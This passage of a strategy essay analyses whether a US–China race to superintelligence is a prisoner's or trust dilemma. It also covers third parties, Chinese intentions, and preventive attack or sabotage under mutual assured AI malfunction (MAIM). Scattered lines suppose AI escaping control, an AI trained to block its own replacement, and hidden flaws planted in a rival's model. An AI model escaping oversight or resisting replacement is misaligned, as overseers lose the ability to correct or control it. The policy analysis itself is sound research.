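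Leaks would also weaken controls. With these values, for each ten-point drop in the chance of a monopoly, the chance of control needed for restraint to match racing falls by about eleven points. If leaks halved both chances, from 60 to 30 per cent for the monopoly and from 50 to 25 per cent for control, racing would still be better, but its advantage would shrink from about 0.07 to 0.02. Poor prospects for nonproliferation are therefore not enough to justify racing. An advocate of racing also has to explain why one state could stop projects that several states working together couldn't.

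The result depends heavily on how much worse coexistence is than a monopoly. If coexistence is worth 0.6 instead of 0.8, restraint needs a 93 per cent chance of control to beat the original 0.544. If it is worth less than about 0.57, restraint is the worse choice even if control is certain. If it is worth 0.95, a 50 per cent chance is enough. Advocates of racing usually say that the United States wants security, not an empire, and a government that meant this would value coexistence almost as highly as a monopoly.

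The danger of the race itself affects the choice more than fear of the rival does. If a rival's dominance and uncontrolled spread were both as bad as catastrophe, the chance of control that restraint needs would rise only from 62 to 63 per cent, because near that threshold both plans run about the same risk of ending in one of those two outcomes. But if racing carried a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, restraint would need only a 38 per cent chance of control.

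### Adding a rival

This calculation assumes the rival's behaviour is fixed. But a rival that sees a state racing may start to race too, which would raise the risk of catastrophe and lower the state's odds of winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs an advocate of racing has in mind, then revise them. The table shows a state's payoffs in both versions and in Katzke and Futerman's example. The rival faces the same payoffs.

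| The state | Its rival | The case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, revised | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case for racing is that states face a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races gets a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races, so each state races whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

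Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three of these numbers. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because states that cooperate can reduce the risks further and become less likely to fight. The result is a trust dilemma, because a state whose rival shows restraint now gets 5 if it does the same and only 3 if it races.

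The last change matters most. After the first two, a state still gains nothing by holding back (racing yields 3 against 3 for restraint if the other state holds back, and 1 against 0 if it races). On these numbers, the argument works only if cooperation is worth a good deal more than the mere absence of a race. But the numbers may also overstate the value of racing alone. They include the catastrophic risks only when both states race, though a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. If those risks pushed the value of racing alone below 3, mutual restraint would be stable without any extra benefit from cooperation.

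Katzke and Futerman's printed table must list the column player's payoff first, which reverses the usual convention. When the row player cooperates and the column player defects, the table gives the payoffs as "2,0". In the usual order, the state that held back would get 2 and the racer 0. Holding back would then give a state a higher payoff whatever its rival did (10 against 0, or 2 against 1), so neither state would need to trust the other. The game is a trust dilemma, with the two stable outcomes their text describes (mutual restraint and mutual racing), only if the column player's payoff comes first. The table above follows that reading.

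### How much trust restraint needs

Let a be the value of mutual restraint, b of racing alone, m of mutual racing and s of holding back alone. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth pa + (1 − p)s and racing is worth pb + (1 − p)m. When a is greater than b, restraint is better if

p > (m − s) / [(a − b) + (m − s)].

Here m − s is what a state loses by holding back while its rival races, and a − b is what it loses by racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs again give one in nine. The revised payoffs of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who intend only the order of their numbers to matter, give 1/(2 + 1), or one in three.

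Restraint requires less trust in Katzke and Futerman's account because they value racing alone so little, given the dangers of war, loss of control and the end of the winner's democracy. Suppose a state values a safe monopoly at 12, slightly more than mutual restraint, and any other result of racing alone at 0. It would value racing alone at 2 only if it put its chance of avoiding all three dangers at one in six. If it put the chance at two in three, racing alone would be worth 8, and restraint would again need one-in-three trust. Above five in six, it would race however much it trusted its rival. Much of the disagreement about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma comes from different estimates of this probability.

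States can also lower the amount of trust they need. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state publicly promise to hold back if the other does, since breaking the promise would hurt that state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want verification and enforcement, for example through severe economic sanctions. If sanctions took 2 points from a state that raced alone, the threshold in their revised game would fall from one in three to one in five. But a state that expected superintelligence to make it dominant within months might not care much about sanctions.

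### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, a philosophy teacher asks how likely disaster must be before the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone gets 1 if it stays in control, and −k if the AI escapes and dooms everyone. If q is the probability of doom, building alone is worth (1 − q) − kq. This is less than 0, and a mutual pause is therefore stable, when

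q > 1 / (1 + k).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, q must exceed 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because neither a mutual pause nor building alone involves losing.

The fear of losing still matters. It can't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. If k = 9, the risk of doom is 20 per cent and losing is worth −1, a state should pause if it is more than about 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If losing is worth −5, the threshold rises to about 71 per cent. In that case, two governments could both prefer a mutual pause and still race because each is only 60 per cent sure that the other will pause.

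One reader of the post doubted that leaders would weigh the harm of doom so much more heavily than the benefit of winning, since superintelligence could let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that most people in government don't yet take life extension into account. If they start to, a leader's personal interest in racing could be stronger than the state's, especially if the leader is old.

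### Four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state may have selfish reasons to accept a moratorium. Dung is one of the co-authors, and two others belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once between racing and pausing, and the game ends when one of them builds superintelligence. The choice depends on four variables:

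- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in things like computing power, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so when W is 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built it. It is measured against the value of a safe win and can be greater than 1.
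- Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent for a state that races and wins, and at zero for one that pauses and wins. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of disasters on this scale at 10 per cent or more. In an older survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 per cent. The 15 per cent is a judgement between these figures, and none of the surveys included a question about a race between states.

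If P is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, a mutual pause is stable when C is above

(W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

This is the laggard's condition, which is harder to meet than the frontrunner's. Both states prefer to pause whatever the other does when C is above

(0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × P − 1.

For two equally capable states (P = 0.5), the settings that Roussel and colleagues use for their charts give these thresholds:

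| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, in the region called Preemption, both states race. Between the two thresholds, in Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above the higher threshold, in Safe Harmony, both states pause without needing to trust each other.

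The remaining outcome, Subversion, requires a clear lead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it is unlikely to win otherwise. A mutual pause is stable only when C is above 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the states are equal. A large American lead might therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

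A smaller winner's advantage and greater uncertainty both make a pause easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues say uncertainty has this effect because neither side can be sure a sprint would succeed, but in their equations one of the two always wins. A higher σ makes the result depend less on speed, so racing does less to improve a side's chance of winning. The pause also depends on the assumed risk of racing. If that risk were 5 per cent instead of 15, a stable pause between equal states in the first row would need C to be above 2.9. If it were 30 per cent, a C of 0.6 would be enough.

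When W is 1, a C of 1.6 means that the gap in value between losing and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. Many people would think extinction is worse than that. But a government that sees foreign domination as almost as bad as extinction has a much lower C. With the values at the start of this section, 0.2 for domination and 0 for catastrophe, C would be only 0.25, and both states would race. The single-state calculation could favour restraint because it included controlled coexistence, which this model leaves out.

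That omission also affects what "pausing" means. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, later and without any risk, so the comparison is between a dangerous race and slow development that is sure to be safe. This makes pausing look better than it is. A real moratorium might end before anyone knew how to control superintelligence, or might leave the world without its benefits for decades.

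Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe that losing control would do great harm. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll that year in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Chinese Communist Party's warning in *Qiushi* is better evidence. But a government can fear catastrophe and still think a race is worth the risk. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing.

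### When the danger falls on everyone

Even the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including the developer, gives a state reason to hold back only if the state's own choice changes that risk. Two economists and their colleagues have shown this in different ways.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, let two countries develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one gets there first. It receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline pace against an accelerating rival has a chance x of less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

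(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma if c is larger. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. That is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so both countries accelerate unless c is above 1.6.

Leaks make B larger, because the loser can soon copy the winner. If B rose from 2 to 6, a country would gain only 0.8 by accelerating, and half as much danger would be enough to make restraint stable. B rises only if the loser can use what it copies without causing a disaster. If wide spread is dangerous, both A and B fall, but the gap between them still shrinks, and that gap is a country's only reason to accelerate.

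If a rival accelerates, a state's best reply is to accelerate too, however large c is. The danger exists whether or not the state accelerates, so c appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan reaches a bleaker result with a model in which states choose when to act. Because both sides share the cost of catastrophe, that cost drops out of the condition that determines when they race, and they speed up even though they know the danger.

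Whether racing serves a state's interest depends mainly on whether holding back would make the world safer. If the rival would build an equally dangerous superintelligence a few months later, a state that holds back loses its lead and saves nobody. Roussel and colleagues get a more hopeful result partly because the risk in their model depends on how carefully the winner worked, so a cautious state that wins prevents the catastrophe. A state with a lead of several years could use it to work carefully and still win. With a lead of a few weeks, Tan's result is closer to the truth, unless the rival can be persuaded to stop too.

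Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer contest, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. If countries stick to one strategy, mutual restraint is stable when the interim return from cautious development exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than

[h / (1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

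With the original numbers and c = 1, the second bracket is 0.6. Cautious development then has to yield only about 0.07 more per round if h is 10 per cent, but 0.6 more if h is 50 per cent. The required gain is smaller when AGI is distant because countries have more time to benefit from cooperation.

Each country could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. Such a threat can sustain cooperation in games that go on indefinitely, but AGI arrives only once, and a country that cheats and gets there first may escape punishment. The threat also works only if each side notices when the other cheats. As AI has advanced through 2026, h has presumably risen, which weakens both supports for restraint at about the time the two governments have started talking.

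Root (2026), another RAND researcher, is more pessimistic about repetition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a one-round game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is that each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse.

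In Root's work, cooperation becomes possible only when the analysis includes dangers that accumulate over time: misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. These could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation. The spread of the technology, which advocates of a monopoly treat as a reason to race, is therefore one of the few things that might lead the rivals to cooperate, but only if they believed a joint effort could contain it.

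### Third parties

The models above have only two players, but a pause by two countries is worth less if others use the time to catch up. Suppose the United States and China both hold back, and t is the probability that somebody else builds superintelligence during their pause, an outcome worth 0 to both. Mutual restraint is then worth a(1 − t) instead of a. If a racing power always beats the third parties, the other payoffs stay the same. The table shows how much each country must now trust the other to hold back for restraint to be worthwhile.

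| Chance that a third party succeeds (t) | With the payoffs of Katzke and Futerman | With the revised payoffs of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 14% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |
| 60% | 33% | No amount is enough |
| 80% | 100% | No amount is enough |

The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma once t passes 80 per cent with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, or 40 per cent with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. Above that threshold, Washington and Beijing could trust each other completely and still race, because each would be better off building superintelligence before a third party did.

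But the table assumes that racing removes the threat from third parties entirely, which is doubtful if the technology leaks. If a third party instead succeeds with probability t whatever the two powers do, all the payoffs shrink in the same proportion, and the trust needed stays at one in nine or one in three. Third parties are therefore a reason to race only to the extent that a race would stop them better than a joint pause would.

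It's not clear that a race would keep third parties from developing superintelligence. They now learn a great deal from the leading laboratories, and a race would keep producing methods for them to copy. During a pause, they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves. They also depend on chips from a few suppliers. Two powers that had agreed to pause would have a common interest in tracking those chips, while racing powers would be too occupied with denying chips to each other to cooperate on this.

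However, a pause becomes harder to maintain every year. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling sixfold a year, a project with only 1/36 of what it needs today would have enough in two years. By then, the winner of a race might have a superintelligence to look for such projects, while the pausing powers would have only their present tools. A pause by two countries is best seen as a way to gain a few years, and its value depends on how they use that time.

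Bringing more countries into the pause helps only if they keep to it. If each of six other countries has an independent 70 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all six do so is about 12 per cent (0.7^6). With a seventh country, it falls to about 8 per cent. This calculation treats cheating by a small country as if it were as dangerous as cheating by a superpower, which is too pessimistic while superintelligence is expensive to build but may not be once it is cheap. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain. They note that a real race might continue after the first superintelligence, as the losers go on to build their own. The winner would then have to stop them or accept their superintelligences, and the prize would be smaller than a two-player model suggests.

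### Is China racing for superintelligence?

In a trust dilemma, the best reply depends on what China will do. Public evidence suggests that the Chinese government has not been racing to superintelligence, but that evidence is limited and somewhat old.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in July 2025 that anyone was in a race to AGI, because governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open. They also cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found no support for a Chinese race in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment and resources. At least one important sign still holds for China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models. A state that hoped to keep superintelligence to itself probably wouldn't let its companies give such models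 away.

Other observers think China has different goals for AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress because of Beijing's priorities and limits on the industry. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, while China may care more about getting AI into wide use. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium*, citing China's latest five-year plan, argues that the race is mostly an American idea and that China wants cheap models and robots for its factories and social services.

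Some evidence, however, suggests that Chinese companies already take superintelligence seriously, and not only AGI. In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Zhipu also plans to develop a model that trains itself. But these companies' ambitions don't show that the Chinese state is racing, just as OpenAI's ambitions don't show that the US government is.

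How long China's apparent restraint lasts may depend on the reason for it. If Beijing prefers wide adoption, it may keep that preference when it has more chips, but if it lacks the computing power for a serious attempt, its restraint may end when its own chip industry catches up. The public evidence fits both explanations, and most of it predates the AI progress of 2026, which has made superintelligence look closer and the reward for racing easier to see. A secret project would be hard to rule out unless it were on the largest scale.

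If China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, moved most of its advanced chips into one programme, or prevented leading researchers from travelling, that would be much better evidence of a race than speeches are. The export controls it proposed in October 2026 could be an early step in this direction, but they are lenient towards open-source releases, which would be odd if China were starting a race for a monopoly.

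The American decision depends mainly on what China would do if the United States held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an American race would make a Chinese one more likely, because it would convince Beijing that restraint was hopeless. They don't say whether the United States should race if China were certain to race regardless, and they think such certainty is unrealistic. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state facing an equally capable racer should still pause if it thinks catastrophe would be bad enough. But if the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty, C, which measures how bad the state thinks catastrophe would be, has to be about 9 to justify pausing.

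Suppose American officials put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 per cent if the United States holds back. That is enough to justify holding back in both trust dilemmas in their original form. It isn't enough if a third party has a 40 per cent chance of exploiting the pause and the weaker of the two sets of payoffs is right. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would serve the United States better however confident officials were of Chinese restraint. Better intelligence on China could resolve some of this uncertainty, but only before a race starts, because once the United States is racing, it is hard to tell whether China is racing in response or had meant to race all along.

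## How rivals might respond with sabotage or preventive war

A state that is losing a race to superintelligence could try to wreck the leader's project while it still has the means. The Chinese government, for example, could do this if it believed that an American project would soon give the United States a monopoly. Political scientists call this a preventive attack because it aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, rather than to head off an imminent attack.

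### Why a bid for monopoly gives others a reason to attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. One reason states fight anyway, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that they can't always trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose one state is getting stronger. Its neighbour would accept the present division of territory and influence if it could count on keeping its share. But the rising state will later be able to demand more, and nothing will hold it to a promise not to. The neighbour may then prefer to fight now, while its chances are better.

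When power shifts slowly, the rising state can offer concessions along the way and its rival has time to adapt. But if the shift takes only months, no concession made beforehand can make up for the decades the rival would spend at the rising state's mercy.

A monopoly on superintelligence would be an extremely large and sudden shift in power, and some Americans have openly said they want something like it. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and imagined an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Such superiority would end the mutual vulnerability that Chinese strategists want to keep between China and the United States.

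The United States could promise to leave China alone. In the December 2025 review *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind a state once it was dominant, since international pressure would no longer work on it. The United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any replacement that lacks this rule. But Washington might not accept such a tight constraint, and Beijing would have to trust that the AI it inspected was the one in use. A dominant United States might also leave China alone because a confrontation would do the United States too much harm. That is more reassuring than a promise, but the potential harm would shrink as American technology improved.

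A simple model shows how much the promise matters. Let m be the rival's estimate of the chance that the racing state gets a monopoly if nobody interferes, and m′ the chance after an attack. Let L be the share of everything the rival values that it would lose under the monopoly. Waiting is then worth 1 − mL. If e is the chance that an attack leads to a nuclear war in which the rival loses everything, attacking is worth (1 − e)(1 − m′L). The rival does better by attacking if e is below

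L(m − m′) / (1 − m′L).

The table gives this limit for an attack that halves the chance of a monopoly.

| Chance of a monopoly without an attack | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war if the rival would lose 80% | If it would lose 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 3% |
| 60% | 32% | 6% |
| 90% | 56% | 10% |

Real governments would probably be much more cautious than this, because they can easily picture a nuclear war, while a future monopoly is speculative. But the pattern is plausible. A believable promise to leave the rival most of what it has would remove most of its reason to attack. Without such a promise, the danger of an attack grows as the bid for monopoly gets closer to succeeding.

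### Leaks or strikes

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the racing state. If foreign spies can steal its secrets, rivals will keep pace and it won't get a monopoly. Better security takes away this peaceful way of keeping up, so rivals may attack instead. It also tends to concentrate the work in a few guarded sites, which makes the project easier to destroy in one attack.

The racing state could also suffer both theft and attack. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with the same models. Russia has less hope of competing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright preventive war if it could no longer steal from its rivals or disrupt their work. A racing state could lose much of its lead to Chinese spies and still frighten Russia enough to attack.

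Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of great-power war only under one of three conditions.

The United States might avoid sabotage or preventive war if its nuclear-armed rivals haven't realised what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would then have no reason to race. That is true if the aim is to beat China, but someone who mainly fears that superintelligence will eventually reach terrorists could want a monopoly even if China were unaware of its potential. The condition probably no longer holds. The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has published writing about intelligence explosions, and Alibaba has a public roadmap to superintelligence. Delaney reported that influential people in China were more sceptical than Americans that language models would lead to superintelligence, which might delay a response, though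 progress in 2026 has given them less reason for doubt.

Another condition is that the United States can hide how far it has got. Katzke and Futerman think energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal its progress. These signs would reveal a large project, but they might not show how close it was to success. That uncertainty wouldn't necessarily protect the project, because a rival government would have to guess and might attack even if the project was nowhere near success.

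The last condition is that China thinks its chance of winning is good enough that it shouldn't risk an attack. This would take a very close race with no time to spare for safety, which rules out Aschenbrenner's plan to build a two-year lead and use part of it for safety. It might be enough for China to expect to catch up before the United States could exploit its lead, which Delaney counts among the main reasons China might not attack. This is the most realistic of these routes to peace, but it works only while a monopoly looks out of reach.

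### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a strategy of deterrence on the threat of attack. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve dominance or to produce AI that nobody controls. If every government knows this, none will dare try for a monopoly. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a first strike. They think the great powers are already approaching this situation.

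The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's version also includes murdering leading researchers, and its last step is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across much of the country.

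Hendrycks and Khoja explain that governments would keep this arrangement stable by telling one another which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. Governments would also avoid hardening their data centres so heavily that it looked like preparation for a bid for dominance, and would gradually add inspections. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs do AI research without human involvement. The arrangement would only need to last some years, until states could replace it with something easier to verify.

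If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works, the argument for racing fails, because rivals would disable the project of any state that tried for a monopoly. If it doesn't work, a racing state has less to fear from sabotage but may have just as much to fear from war.

### Where the red line would be

A deterrent threat needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks one. AI speeds up AI research gradually, so a state could approach full automation of that research without any single step seeming worth a war. Once research was fully automated, the remaining progress to superintelligence might happen too fast for anyone to respond. Inspections would help, but MAIM relies on threats of sabotage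 to get rivals to accept them, and a state can't credibly threaten to punish work that it needs inspections to detect.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

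Vagueness is useful in the case of the power grid, but everybody would notice a national blackout. The early automation of AI research, already under way, looks like normal work at a software company. Trump and Xi announced no limit on it in November. So far, events have supported Abecassis on this point. He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see. That would deter dangerous projects more reliably but would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI.

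### What sabotage could achieve

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could spread its training over many sites, put data centres underground, or rebuild what it lost.

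Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and chip supply would take time and money that the state needs for the race.

A saboteur could also succeed just by delaying its rival. If the United States is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back five, it has one month left in which to stop everyone else. If the United States and China sabotage each other equally, the gap stays the same and both reach superintelligence later. In either case, the racing state doesn't get the quick, clean victory that would make a monopoly possible. Delaney points out that China could also plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the American armed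 forces might then be afraid to use it.

A threat to delay a project may still fail to deter anyone from starting it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state would lose roughly as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose that success is worth 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage works with probability s. Going ahead is then worth 100(1 − s) − 5. If halting is worth nothing, the state will go ahead unless sabotage is more than 95 per cent certain to work. But if halting persuades the rival to halt as well, and the resulting security is worth 60, the state will halt if sabotage has more than a 35 per cent chance of working. Threats of sabotage therefore deter much better when they come with an offer of mutual restraint.

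Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They argue that sabotage would still push it away from the most dangerous methods, and that its refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions to everyone else.

### Whether anyone would dare

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk the more violent steps. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be far more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also observe that governments see training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous.

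Data centres have since become military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But these weren't on American soil, and no nuclear power attacked another. History suggests that whether the target has nuclear weapons matters a great deal. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China couldn't yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons and had only just begun to recover from a famine.

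Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might still use limited means, such as cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited because neither side would want to escalate. China could also target Taiwan's chip industry, slowing an American project by blockading the island without striking the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

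A race could also cause a nuclear war that no government had chosen. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had secretly sabotaged its systems, so both sides could expect to win. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

### What a racing state could do about it

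Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert a preventive attack. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by hardening or hiding its facilities. It can threaten retaliation, which works poorly against sabotage it can't trace. Or it can make restraint more attractive to the rival, for example by sharing technology. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy for the United States that combines hardened sites, deliberate obscurity and a commitment to massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

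These measures interfere with one another. Hardening and secrecy make it harder to reassure a rival, and a rival that sees a project moving underground may decide to attack before the move is complete. Delaney's list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes leaving the laboratories' security below the highest level, so that foreign governments can see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of bombs. Weaker security would also make the weights easier to steal, which could speed up the spread that a monopoly was supposed to prevent.

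Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how capable the other's AI is, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. A racing state could easily move fast, but it is much less likely to be transparent, since that would show rivals what to copy and what to attack.

Other proposals drop the threat of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on withstanding AI-enabled attacks rather than trying to win the race or slow it. A country that could survive a rival's superintelligence would have less reason to attack the rival or to race. It is uncertain whether any country could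 become that resilient.

### How likely an attack is

The most direct assessment of this risk is Burdette and Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines what makes states start preventive wars and applies this to AGI. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

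That second finding is consistent with Mueller's view that preventive attack could appeal to a state that wants to keep its lead in AGI. Such a state would know what the technology can do and might have better means of attack than anyone had before. Winning the race therefore wouldn't end the danger of war, because the winner might attack rivals to protect its lead.

Whether a rival attacks depends as much on what its leaders believe about AGI as on the technology itself. The newsletter Import AI quotes the study's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Advocates of racing try to spread these beliefs, and Americans who convince Washington that the first superintelligence will rule the world may also convince Beijing.

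Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also see reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

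Delaney is unusual in giving numbers. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. The more alarming case, in which China causes the delay but the United States refuses to back down, has a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These estimates don't contradict the RAND finding, since the attacks could all be cyberattacks. They are one researcher's guesses, and the three judgements are hard to separate, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to fight back.

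### What happened in simulation games

Researchers have run war games because there are no real cases to study. Katzke and Futerman cite games by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in which states losing a race to radically transformative AI regularly entered direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought such a state would probably feel justified in attacking, because no treaty guaranteed its independence once the winner deployed its AI.

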